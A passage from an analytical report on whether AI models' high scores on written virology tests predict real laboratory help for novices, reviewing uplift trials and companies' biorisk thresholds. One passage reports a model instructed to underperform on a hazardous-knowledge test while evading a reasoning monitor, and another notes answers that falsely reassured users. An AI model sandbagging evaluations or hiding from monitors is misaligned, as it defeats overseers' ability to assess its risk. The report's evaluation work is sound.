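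Ho and Berg give two reasons to suspect that skeptics overstate the importance of hands-on tacit knowledge. Expert virologists don't seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles, and when they discuss the risks from synthetic virology, they treat it as important but not central. Since some tacit knowledge isn't hands-on, a high score on the written tests should still influence anyone who considers tacit knowledge in general a major barrier.

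Their second reason is sound, and Collins's distinction between kinds of tacit knowledge supports it. The first is weaker because virologists already have the manual skills, and according to Collins, people tend not to mention knowledge when it doesn't occur to them that others lack it. A better guide would be how often beginners fail at each procedure and why, which people who train technicians could record. Ho and Berg themselves think that fully answering the skeptics requires physical tests.

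### The bar exam as a precedent

This problem arose in law before it arose in virology. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on academic and professional exams with the distribution of human scores, and researchers tested language models on the US bar exam, which most lawyers must pass before they can practice. Sühr and colleagues argue that the bar-exam tests drew wide media attention and encouraged misplaced trust. They point to three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by an AI system.

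The sanctions case shows how an inference from an exam score can fail, though a single example doesn't show how often models invent cases, and the lawyers could have checked the citations. Law graduates who know enough to pass hardly ever make up cases, so examiners don't need to test for it. An exam written for people can leave out any trait its candidates reliably have, so a model's score on the same exam doesn't show whether the model has that trait.

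Models newer than GPT-4 may invent less, but the gap in the exam remains, and the VCT has similar ones. Each VCT question comes with a description of the problem and a list of statements to judge. A virologist helping a student would presumably say if the photograph showed too little, or ask what had changed since last week. Evaluators can assume a virologist has these habits, but they would have to test whether a model does.

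### The best case for the inference

Defenders of the inference can point out that many VCT questions came from virologists' own experiments and that a search engine is little help with them, as the novices' score of 5% shows. They can argue that a model that gets more than half right must have learned a good deal of what virologists learned by doing, even if it learned it in words. According to AI Frontiers, the score would therefore be equally informative about work with good aims and work with bad aims.

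Collins's own test partly supports them. Physicists could not tell his answers from a colleague's, so a student with a question might have got a useful reply from him. By the same reasoning, a model with a high VCT score could be a good adviser without being able to do the laboratory work itself.

Researchers who study tests would say that the origin of the questions gives the VCT content validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines this as covering all the important aspects of what a test should measure, and distinguishes it from predictive validity, or how well scores forecast later performance. The VCT's content validity is good for troubleshooting advice but poor for handling. Its predictive validity for models is unknown without later results to check the scores against.

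At best, the comparison gives good reason to think that the model's *K* = +2 in the worked example is real. A technician or working virologist needs almost nothing else, since they have their own *H*. A novice has to supply the rest, including observations that the writer of a troubleshooting question has already made. The writer has noticed that something went wrong, chosen what to describe or photograph, and left out much of what didn't matter.

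A small experiment could show how much of the work lies in noticing a problem. Virologists could photograph every dish they handle for a week, healthy or not, and ask a model and some colleagues which ones need attention, with no list of statements to choose from. If the model did as well as the colleagues, its written answers would be much better evidence that it can spot problems as a trained virologist does.

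## Whether a high-scoring model makes other people succeed at the bench

The argument's fifth premise is that a person or a machine can turn a model's competence into laboratory work. Researchers have tested this mostly with people, by giving some novices a language model and others only the internet, then comparing what the two groups achieve.

The two largest studies of this kind gave their novices access to much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The models helped a great deal with the written and computer-based tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study, but only a little or not at all with the physical tasks in Hong and colleagues' study.

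### Novices with a model on written tests

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the ten novices who took the written tests used models for some tasks and only the internet for others, so each person's work with models could be compared with their own work without them. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computer-based tasks, mostly one each, either with models or with only the internet.

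Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with models, somewhat more than threefold. The headline figure, that they were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The effect is large by either measure, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, excludes a small one.

Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. On the VCT, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. On the HPCT, which covers practical work on pathogens, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts scored higher on the MBCT, which covers routine molecular biology, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

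The models made no clear difference on one task, a long virology design problem. Novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without them. All the novices had received the published paper that described the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that they therefore only had to read one paper instead of searching the literature. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks was in finding the right information quickly. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

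### What gets lost between the model and its user

Novices using models often scored lower than the models alone. On the MBCT, the models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a collection of practical biology tasks, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. Their scores were level on the HPCT. Novices using models clearly beat the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of general academic knowledge, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Some participants had found that test's questions posted in full online, so this exception deserves little weight.

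A novice who had copied the best model's answers would have matched its score. Many participants didn't trust the models enough to do that. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a novice who reverses even a small share of a model's judgments can score much lower than the model. Suppose a question has six statements and a novice reverses each of the model's judgments with a probability of 10.5%, independently. The chance of leaving all six unchanged is about 51%. If the reversals never corrected a wrong answer, that would be enough to cut a score of 49.2% to 25.3%. Choosing a weaker model would also have lowered scores. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which came out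 halfway through the study.

The novices were also overconfident in their answers. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. A confident mistake on a written test loses one mark, but in a laboratory it can waste a week, because the novice carries on with the wrong material until something visibly fails.

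Copying the model's answers would have avoided most of the loss on paper, but a novice at the bench also has to describe the problem to the model and carry out its instructions.

### The laboratory trial

One of the laboratory trial's organizers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that they ran it because models were beating experts on biology tests by early 2025, but it was unclear how much this would help a novice do laboratory work.

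Hong and colleagues recruited people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, so they started ahead of the philosophers and political scientists in the written study. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

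The researchers chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI because of their scores on the VCT, on ProtocolQA and on a test about DNA cloning. They assumed, as comparisons with experts' scores suggest, that a model that does well on such tests would be useful in the laboratory. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were switched off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a weak result.

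The participants had five tasks: pipetting accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling two DNA constructs, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff stated the goals but gave no protocols. Participants chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

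The table gives the share of each group that succeeded. The figures for pipetting, cloning, virus production and RNA are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| DNA cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
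| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core sequence. The model group was ahead on four of the five separate tasks, but chance could explain each of those leads. The strongest was in cell culture, where a lead at least that large would occur in about 6% of such trials if the models made no difference (P = 0.059). That was a test for benefit only, and one that also allowed for harm would give a P value of roughly 0.1.

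Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the lead in cell culture was larger (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because people whose experiments are going badly may be more likely to stop coming.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimate that a model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an 85.5% probability that models help at all. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could modestly reduce a novice's chance of success or more than double it.

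On the VCT, by comparison, access to similar models multiplied novices' scores by more than five. This contrast is partly arithmetic, since the internet group succeeded 55% of the time in cell culture, and that rate can't rise by more than a factor of 1.8. But the group succeeded 12% of the time or less on two other tasks and the core sequence, where a fivefold gain was possible but didn't occur.

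### How far the participants got

Counting only final successes leaves out much of what happened. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 stages and found the model group ahead at all but one, the final stage of cloning. In cell culture, people in the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the other group.

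A lead at 21 of 22 stages is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who reaches the fifth stage of a task has passed the first four, so one early advantage is counted several times. Hong and colleagues allowed for this by comparing how far each person got in each task. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability that the models helped, depending on the task.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, fairly describes a positive trend that fell short of statistical significance. How much the trend matters depends on whether the people who got further would have finished with more time. Many did finish in cell culture. In cloning, the model group's lead had disappeared by the last stage, so a longer trial might not have helped them.

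### The forecasts and the trial's power

In a survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) predicted that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

Forecasters slightly overestimated the novices and greatly overestimated how much models would help them. If the true rate in the internet group had been 12%, about nine of the 76 people would have been expected to finish, and the chance of five or fewer finishing would have been about one in ten. If the true rate in the model group had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have been expected to finish, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been around one in a million.

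Hong and colleagues had made a similar mistake. They planned the trial's size from pilot simulations, which suggested success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

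The trial therefore rules out the forecast success rate for people with models, but not the forecast ratio. Forecasters expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the core sequence (0.24 to 2.62).

According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters thought that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people, so they did not treat bench results as a direct measure of danger. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the trial's results, but they had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the convergence can't be attributed to the trial alone.

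### Where the help ran out

In the trial, the models' clearest benefit was in cell culture, and they gave no visible benefit in DNA cloning. This is the opposite of the previous section's example of knowledge (*K*) and handling skill (*H*), where good advice could make up for poor handling skill in cloning but not in cell culture.

In cloning, the participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and reagents before they could start, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the models' answers rather than the participants' manual skill. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar weakness when it tested models on designing plasmids, the small circles of DNA used in cloning. The models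 could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to join them in the correct order.

The fourth premise also fails here, because the models were chosen partly for their scores on cloning questions, and those scores did not show whether the models could do the sequence work the task needed. A human expert who answered such questions well could presumably have picked out the right fragments.

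More than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture, so the task was easier than its reputation suggests. Hong and colleagues think this challenges the assumption that cell culture depends on know-how passed on by a mentor. The result also gives some support to the reader who told Olvera that handling skill is a low barrier, at least for this type of cell and for people with eight weeks to practice.

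Participants with models sent them an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video shows how to hold a flask, which is hard to learn from text. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful in cell culture, although the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a moderate link. A nonverbal reasoning test predicted success better than the amount of model use did. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success in cell culture, roughly the same as the 1.8 for having a model.

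During the trial, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that it did. Those without models overestimated the help a model would give, as the forecasters had.

One explanation is that novices don't know what to ask, unlike the experts who write the VCT's questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) accordingly suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do.

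The trial does not support this idea. Participants with more biology experience did not benefit more in cell culture, and the estimated benefit was slightly smaller for them. But most participants had very little experience, so the comparison shows hardly anything about whether someone with a biology degree would benefit more.

### No experts at the bench

Hong and colleagues had no group of experts attempt the tasks. Their trial can show whether models improve novices' results, but not whether a novice with a model works at the level of an expert. On a written test, that comparison is simple. The share of the gap between novices and experts that a model closes is

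S = (M − I)/(E − I)

where *M* is the success rate of novices with a model, *I* that of novices with only the internet, and *E* that of experts. On the VCT, S is (27.7 − 5.1)/(22.2 − 5.1), or about 132%, so the model closes the whole gap and carries novices past the experts. On the HPCT it is 150%.

For the laboratory tasks, *E* is missing. If 95% of trained scientists would have passed the cell culture task under the same conditions, the models closed about a third of the gap. If only 70% would have passed, the models closed about nine-tenths, and the result would look almost as impressive as the VCT's. These pass rates are hypothetical. A scientist in an unfamiliar laboratory, with no protocol and an inventory full of irrelevant materials, might fail more often than her colleagues would expect.

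In cloning, the novices with models did slightly worse than those without, so S is negative whatever the value of *E*, as long as the experts do better than novices.

The virus production task comes closest to having an expert standard. After the trial, but before they knew who had used a model, the researchers lowered the pass mark to a fifth of its original value, partly to match what their own staff could achieve. Someone who passed had therefore reached a yield typical of the staff. But we don't know how often staff would have passed or how long they would have taken.

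### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet. The work took three days, and each person could try twice.

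On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favorable to it would occur about 26% of the time. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without had completed all three days. The researchers found proinsulin in samples from three people with the model and two without, so one person in each group had completed the steps without producing detectable proinsulin.

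Experts helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the experts gave more help to people without the model, that help would have hidden some of the model's benefit. The researchers also concluded that the task was too easy to show much uplift, since most people completed it without a model.

The pilot was more informative about how a model's help can fail. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it confidently told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down. A written test would not detect either fault, because nobody is operating equipment or waiting for an answer in the middle of an experiment.

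Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that statistical testing makes little sense for studies of this kind because people and conditions vary too much. They would rather collect detailed descriptions of how people work with a model. Such descriptions help explain a result, as the red button shows. But variation among people and conditions is also a reason to use larger groups, since observers of five people can't tell how much of what they see is typical.

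### The UK institute's novices

The UK AI Security Institute reports a larger effect on a task that falls between a written test and a physical one. It asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet.

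The practical effect depends on what share of the internet group succeeded, which the Institute's report does not give. If 10% of that group wrote a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 34% of the model group did. If the internet group's share was 30%, the model group's would be about 67%.

The protocols had to be good enough to work, and the Institute checked its scoring by having selected model-written protocols carried out in a wet lab. This is a stronger test than a multiple-choice question, but the people who wrote the protocols didn't have to carry them out. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices with models also made faster progress in planning, such as in requesting materials, but their lead shrank or vanished by the end of the harder tasks. Both results would make sense if models help most with writing things down.

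The Institute also reports that novices in its own studies could complete difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for either claim and mentions no group without a model. Such a group matters because over half of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial succeeded at cell culture without a model. Heavier users may have succeeded more often because the model helped, or because determined people both ask more questions and repeat failed experiments more often. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success.

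### Trials with newer models

Models have improved considerably since the summer of 2025. The trial's participants had o3 and, from the fifth week, GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra scores 12 points higher than o3 on the VCT. Hong and colleagues warn that their results are not an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and that people are also getting better at using the models.

No published laboratory trial appears to have used models from 2026, and none appears to have compared trained scientists who had a model with colleagues who didn't. The second gap is more serious. Hong and colleagues point to demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers, but these don't show how the researchers would have done without the systems.

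Reflection AI ran a small trial with 2026 models in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus but did no laboratory work. They used either an early version of the company's model Beam or a competitor's model, Kimi K3, and the company scored their plans against 14 indicators of laboratory success. The novices with Beam produced fewer plans that scored above zero, and their top score was lower.

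The two models had scored almost the same on the HPCT, although Kimi K3 was well ahead on the MBCT. If the difference in the plans were real, it would suggest that a test about pathogens is a poor guide to which model helps novices more. The trial was too small to establish that, and the company says the result is not statistically significant. Reflection AI says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

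### A direct test of the comparison

So far, virologists have taken the written tests used in expert comparisons, and novices have done the experiments in laboratory trials. A direct test would have the same scientists take the written test, advise novices and do the laboratory task themselves.

The researchers would recruit scientists in the relevant field and give them and the model the same written questions about the procedures in the trial. They would then randomly assign novices to three groups, all with internet access. The first group would have no other help, the second could also use the model, and the third could also consult one of the scientists, who would answer questions and look at photographs through the same kind of chat window as the model. The scientists could not enter the laboratory. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from would judge the results, as in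 Hong and colleagues' trial.

Finally, the scientists would attempt the tasks themselves, under the same rules as the novices. This would supply the missing *E* and show whether the scientists in the baseline can do the work. They should go last because working in the laboratory would teach them its quirks and make them better advisers than the model could be.

Suppose the model has outscored these scientists on the written questions. The table gives four possible results for the novices, with invented success rates.

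| Internet only | With the model | With a scientist | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 80% | 65% | The model's lead on paper carries over to its advice |
| 55% | 70% | 70% | The model advises about as well as the scientists, but its lead on paper brings no extra benefit |
| 55% | 60% | 80% | The scientists' advice contains something that the test doesn't measure |
| 55% | 56% | 57% | Advice from outside the laboratory hardly matters, whoever gives it |

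Readers of expert comparisons rarely consider the possibility in the last row, that even a virologist advising by chat can't help a beginner. If that is true, a model that matches or beats virologists on written tests can't be expected to help either, and the weak results of the summer 2025 trial would reflect the limits of advice rather than a weakness in the models. No existing study can distinguish this possibility from the one in the third row.

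If novices sent the scientists as many messages as they sent the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, and each took three minutes to answer, the test would need about 3,400 hours of expert time for a group of 75 novices over 39 sessions, or roughly two working years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in cell culture, it would need about 200 novices in each group. Researchers could reduce that number by measuring how long people take to succeed, which gives more information than whether they succeed.

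They could also follow Romero-Severson and colleagues' recommendation to divide a procedure into independent segments and have everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. A novice who ruins the first stage of cloning would receive working material for the next, so each person would contribute several results. In Hong and colleagues' trial, by contrast, only people who had kept cells alive could attempt virus production.

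An easier first step could use existing data. Hong and colleagues recorded the conversations between their participants and the models. Virologists, molecular biologists and the models of 2026 could answer a sample of the novices' questions, including those with vague wording and blurred photographs. Judges who knew how the experiment turned out, but not the source of each answer, could then decide which answer would have solved the problem. This would be the first comparison of models and experts on questions that beginners ask at the bench rather than questions written by experts. It would not show whether the novice could have carried out the better answer, and a better answer would have led to different follow-up questions.

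Romero-Severson and colleagues propose using large laboratory trials to build written tests of this kind. Once researchers know at which points a model's help changed the outcome, they can recreate those situations with text, images and video, and test every new model on them. They could run such a test within days of a model's release, and its scores would have a known link to laboratory outcomes, at least for the models and novices in the original trial.

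## What scoring above or below experts justifies in a risk decision

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide how tightly to guard a new flagship model against misuse in biology. No published laboratory trial appeared to have used a model from that year, so both companies relied on other evidence, including written tests with expert baselines, which they weigh very differently.

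### How OpenAI uses the comparison

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It rates a model Critical if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. High models get extra protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring and restricted access.

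OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory know-how is a main bottleneck for novices, so it uses experts' scores on its four wet-lab tests as indicative thresholds for the High level. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution, though it says wet-lab uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

The thresholds come from the experts' scores, but only the hypothesis links them to novices. If novices mostly fail for another reason, such as ordering the wrong materials, a model could pass all four tests and still be of little use to them.

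OpenAI also has to decide how many passes are enough. In August it applied a majority rule to the three Critical tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and skipped one because the model had already missed the thresholds on the other two. If OpenAI applied the same rule to the High tests and retired the two it suspects are saturated, Astra would have one pass and one failure, with no majority either way.

### How Anthropic uses it

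In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. The protections were designed for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 could do this. Ho and Berg quote the company as calling the step precautionary and provisional because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

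Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model reported many kinds of evidence, including expert red-teaming (specialists probing a model for dangerous help), virology tests and trials with people. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 participants in one trial had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

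Ho and Berg found the trial's threshold of a fivefold uplift puzzling. The internet group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%, which makes sense only if scores could go above 100%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons with such potential.

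The virologists' score plays a small part in the CB-1 rating of Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). In the model's system card, Anthropic uses the experts' average of 22.1% on the VCT to mark "notable" performance, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that the model passes CB-1, but treats it as passing because it is generally more capable than earlier models that the company already treated as passing. A VCT score of 45% or 70% would presumably have led to the same rating.

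For CB-2, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers in a much stronger group of people, but the model still fell short of the threshold. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had given 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market a task in predicting the properties of RNA sequences and designing new ones. Anthropic regards automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient", so a high score could not settle the rating.

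Experts who worked with the model had more influence. They rated how much it helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, and the biologists' median was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists rated it as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Nobody rated it as equal to a world-leading expert. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, figures that turned out to be guesses, and answers that reassured users about practical obstacles until someone objected. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward. A test that asks people to judge a prepared list of statements would miss most of these problems.

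Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease with a model's help. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. This suggests that the model closed much of the gap between specialists and generalists, but all five teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how wide the gap would have been without it.

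An outside analysis, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, supports the CB-2 decision but objects that it depends on subjective ratings by possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological assessment. The review also estimates that the people who did the RNA task had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model. If so, the model's result understates its ability. Ho and Berg had already argued that outside evaluators deserve more trust, because developers have an incentive to test too little.

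### Why a low score is stronger evidence than a high one

Both companies' decisions fit Ho and Berg's view that a poor score on these tests is reassuring, while a good one is highly ambiguous. A numerical example with invented probabilities shows why.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 new models would help a novice at the bench, and that 95% of those 300 and 50% of the other 700 beat the experts on a written test. Then 285 helpful models and 350 unhelpful ones beat the experts, so beating them raises the probability that a model is helpful from 30% to 45% (285 out of 635). Only 15 of the 365 models that don't beat the experts are helpful, which lowers the probability for those models to about 4%.

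This happens because a model that helps people do laboratory work almost certainly has the knowledge the test measures, but a model can have that knowledge without helping anyone. The table shows how the result depends on the two shares when 30% of models are helpful.

| Helpful models that beat the experts | Unhelpful models that beat the experts | Chance of being helpful after a pass | Chance of being helpful after a failure | Share of all models that pass |
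|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% | 64% |
| 70% | 50% | 38% | 20% | 56% |
| 99% | 95% | 31% | 8% | 96% |

In the middle row, a failure is much less reassuring because three in ten helpful models miss the bar. A helpful model might refuse questions it could answer, or its developer might not bring out its full ability. OpenAI describes its own results as lower bounds for this second reason. The test might also measure the wrong skill, since a model could help beginners mainly by explaining simple procedures patiently, which the VCT's niche problems don't test.

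A model could also do badly on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions it missed as a result. Astra was following instructions, and the experiment does not show that it has held back on any real biology test. But a developer who wants to rely on a low score now has to rule out deliberate underperformance.

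OpenAI rated Astra High after it passed three of the four tests, and the company had good reasons to discount the failure. The tests overlap heavily, and on ProtocolQA, the one Astra failed, the bar was a strong scientist's score, while Astra scored about as well as a typical scientist. If the tests were instead independent and each had the shares in the table's top row, the asymmetry would make the one failure outweigh the three passes. The probability would fall from 30% to about 23%, and the High rating would look odd.

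### When nearly every model passes

As models improve, more of the unhelpful ones also beat the experts. In the table's bottom row, 95% of unhelpful models do, so a pass raises the probability that a model is helpful only from 30% to 31%. A failure would still be informative, but only about 4% of models fail.

Almost every model that a developer would consider safeguarding now scores above the experts on the VCT, since even open models beat the experts' average. This was already nearly true when the test came out. According to AI Frontiers, in April 2025 GPT-4o, then nearly a year old, beat 53% of the virologists, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 67%, and o3 was in the 95th percentile.

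How much this matters depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose, again with invented figures, that leaving a helpful model unguarded is 20 times as bad as the burden of guarding a model, and that the safeguards prevent all the harm. Guarding is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is helpful exceeds 5%. With the shares in the top row, the developer should guard the model if it passes the test, when the chance is 45%, but not if it fails, when the chance is 4%. With those in the bottom row, the developer should guard the model whatever its score, because the chance is 31% after a pass and 8% after a failure.

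The same arithmetic makes sense of Anthropic's reasoning in 2025. If a developer should act at a 5% chance that a model helps novices, it should act unless it has evidence strong enough to bring the chance below 5%, even if it has no evidence that the model does help them. Opus 4's passes mattered mainly because failing the tests could have provided evidence to lower that chance.

Developers could consider how far a model outscores experts instead of whether it does, but small differences between leading models are unreliable. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the changes meaningful.

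A higher bar would separate the models again, but experts' scores can't be used to decide where to set it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the VCT, beating every expert who had taken it, so no expert has reached a bar of 70%. Evaluators could use laboratory results as a reference point instead. They could treat o3's VCT score of about 44% as the level associated with the modest benefit in Hong and colleagues' trial, and run new trials when models score far above it. The bar would then depend on a physical outcome instead of the virologists' average.

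### What each side would count as new evidence

Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely justified in 2025, although they see no strong evidence in the existing tests that models enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They consider it enough that the risk is plausible and the tests can't exclude it. They want harder tests, physical trials and more openness about methods, but they don't expect a trial to settle the question. A trial could overestimate the danger if the task is too simple or the laboratory comes fully equipped, and underestimate it if participants have less time and determination than a real attacker.

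AI Frontiers' essay takes the scores to show that models already increase the risk. It estimates that there are a few hundred virologists from top programs, and argues that giving their skills to hundreds of millions of people would make a deliberate release orders of magnitude more likely. This argument holds only if a model can pass on a virologist's skills as well as her answers. For the mid-2025 models, Hong and colleagues estimated that novices with a model were 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks as novices without one, with an upper limit of 2.35. That is far less than an increase of orders of magnitude per person, though a trial can't measure whether more people would try.

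The essay also objects to the companies' thresholds because a virologist with enough skill to do serious harm might score below them. About four in five virologists would score below OpenAI's 31% threshold on the VCT. One answer is that a virologist is dangerous partly because of her manual skill, which a model with the same score lacks, so the threshold for a model can reasonably be higher. Anthropic's use of the average avoids the objection, and both thresholds give the same result for today's leading models.

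The essay's best argument, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for proof will release a dangerous model before it can protect it. That is a good reason to prepare early, even for someone who considers the VCT weak evidence, but a weaker reason to keep strict limits on legitimate researchers indefinitely. A large trial that found no benefit from current models should count in deciding whether to keep those limits.

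Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also argue that existing models have raised the danger. They favor benchmarks that follow the structure of the whole task and test whether a model can guide a user through each element essential to success. A model's failure at one of these elements would then be more reassuring than a middling average score.

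Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the studies available at the time in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They judged that the research was immature and often speculative, and that models at the time posed no immediate risk. They compared four studies of language models. One had no internet-only group, two (with 45 and 100 participants) found no statistically significant uplift, and the fourth reported "minor uplift" without full statistics. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, took part in three of the four.

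Part of Peppin and colleagues' argument is now out of date. The fivefold gain on the VCT by novices in Zhang and colleagues' study shows that models add something to a search engine on written tasks. The rest of the argument has held up better. Information is an early step in a process that also requires materials, equipment, trained hands and a way to release the agent, and Peppin and colleagues ask for controlled studies that connect a model's information with the later steps. Hong and colleagues' trial did this for bench work, but it left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory.

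Hong and colleagues conclude that safety assessments need validation in the physical world, repeated as models and users change. Their own trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which shows how much a trial's size matters. Suppose a helpful model doubles those odds, the chance of a false alarm is 5%, and the probability that the model is helpful is the same invented 30% before the trial. Finding no significant difference in their trial then lowers that probability only to about 22%. In a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the same finding would lower it to 8%, and a positive result would raise it to 87%. Passing any of the written tests in the table above would leave it well below 87%.

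Anyone who was worried before the summer of 2025 could reasonably still be worried afterwards, and the trial supports skeptics less than the phrase "no significant difference" suggests. Precaution is the better policy while the evidence is this limited, provided developers describe it as precaution.

### Wording a report can defend

Many overstatements come from leaving out a few words, such as "written questions". The table pairs claims the evidence supports with stronger ones it doesn't.

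| A report can write | A report can't write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "On average, the model outscored 36 virologists on written troubleshooting questions" | "The model outperforms virologists in the laboratory" | Neither the virologists nor the model did any laboratory work for the test |
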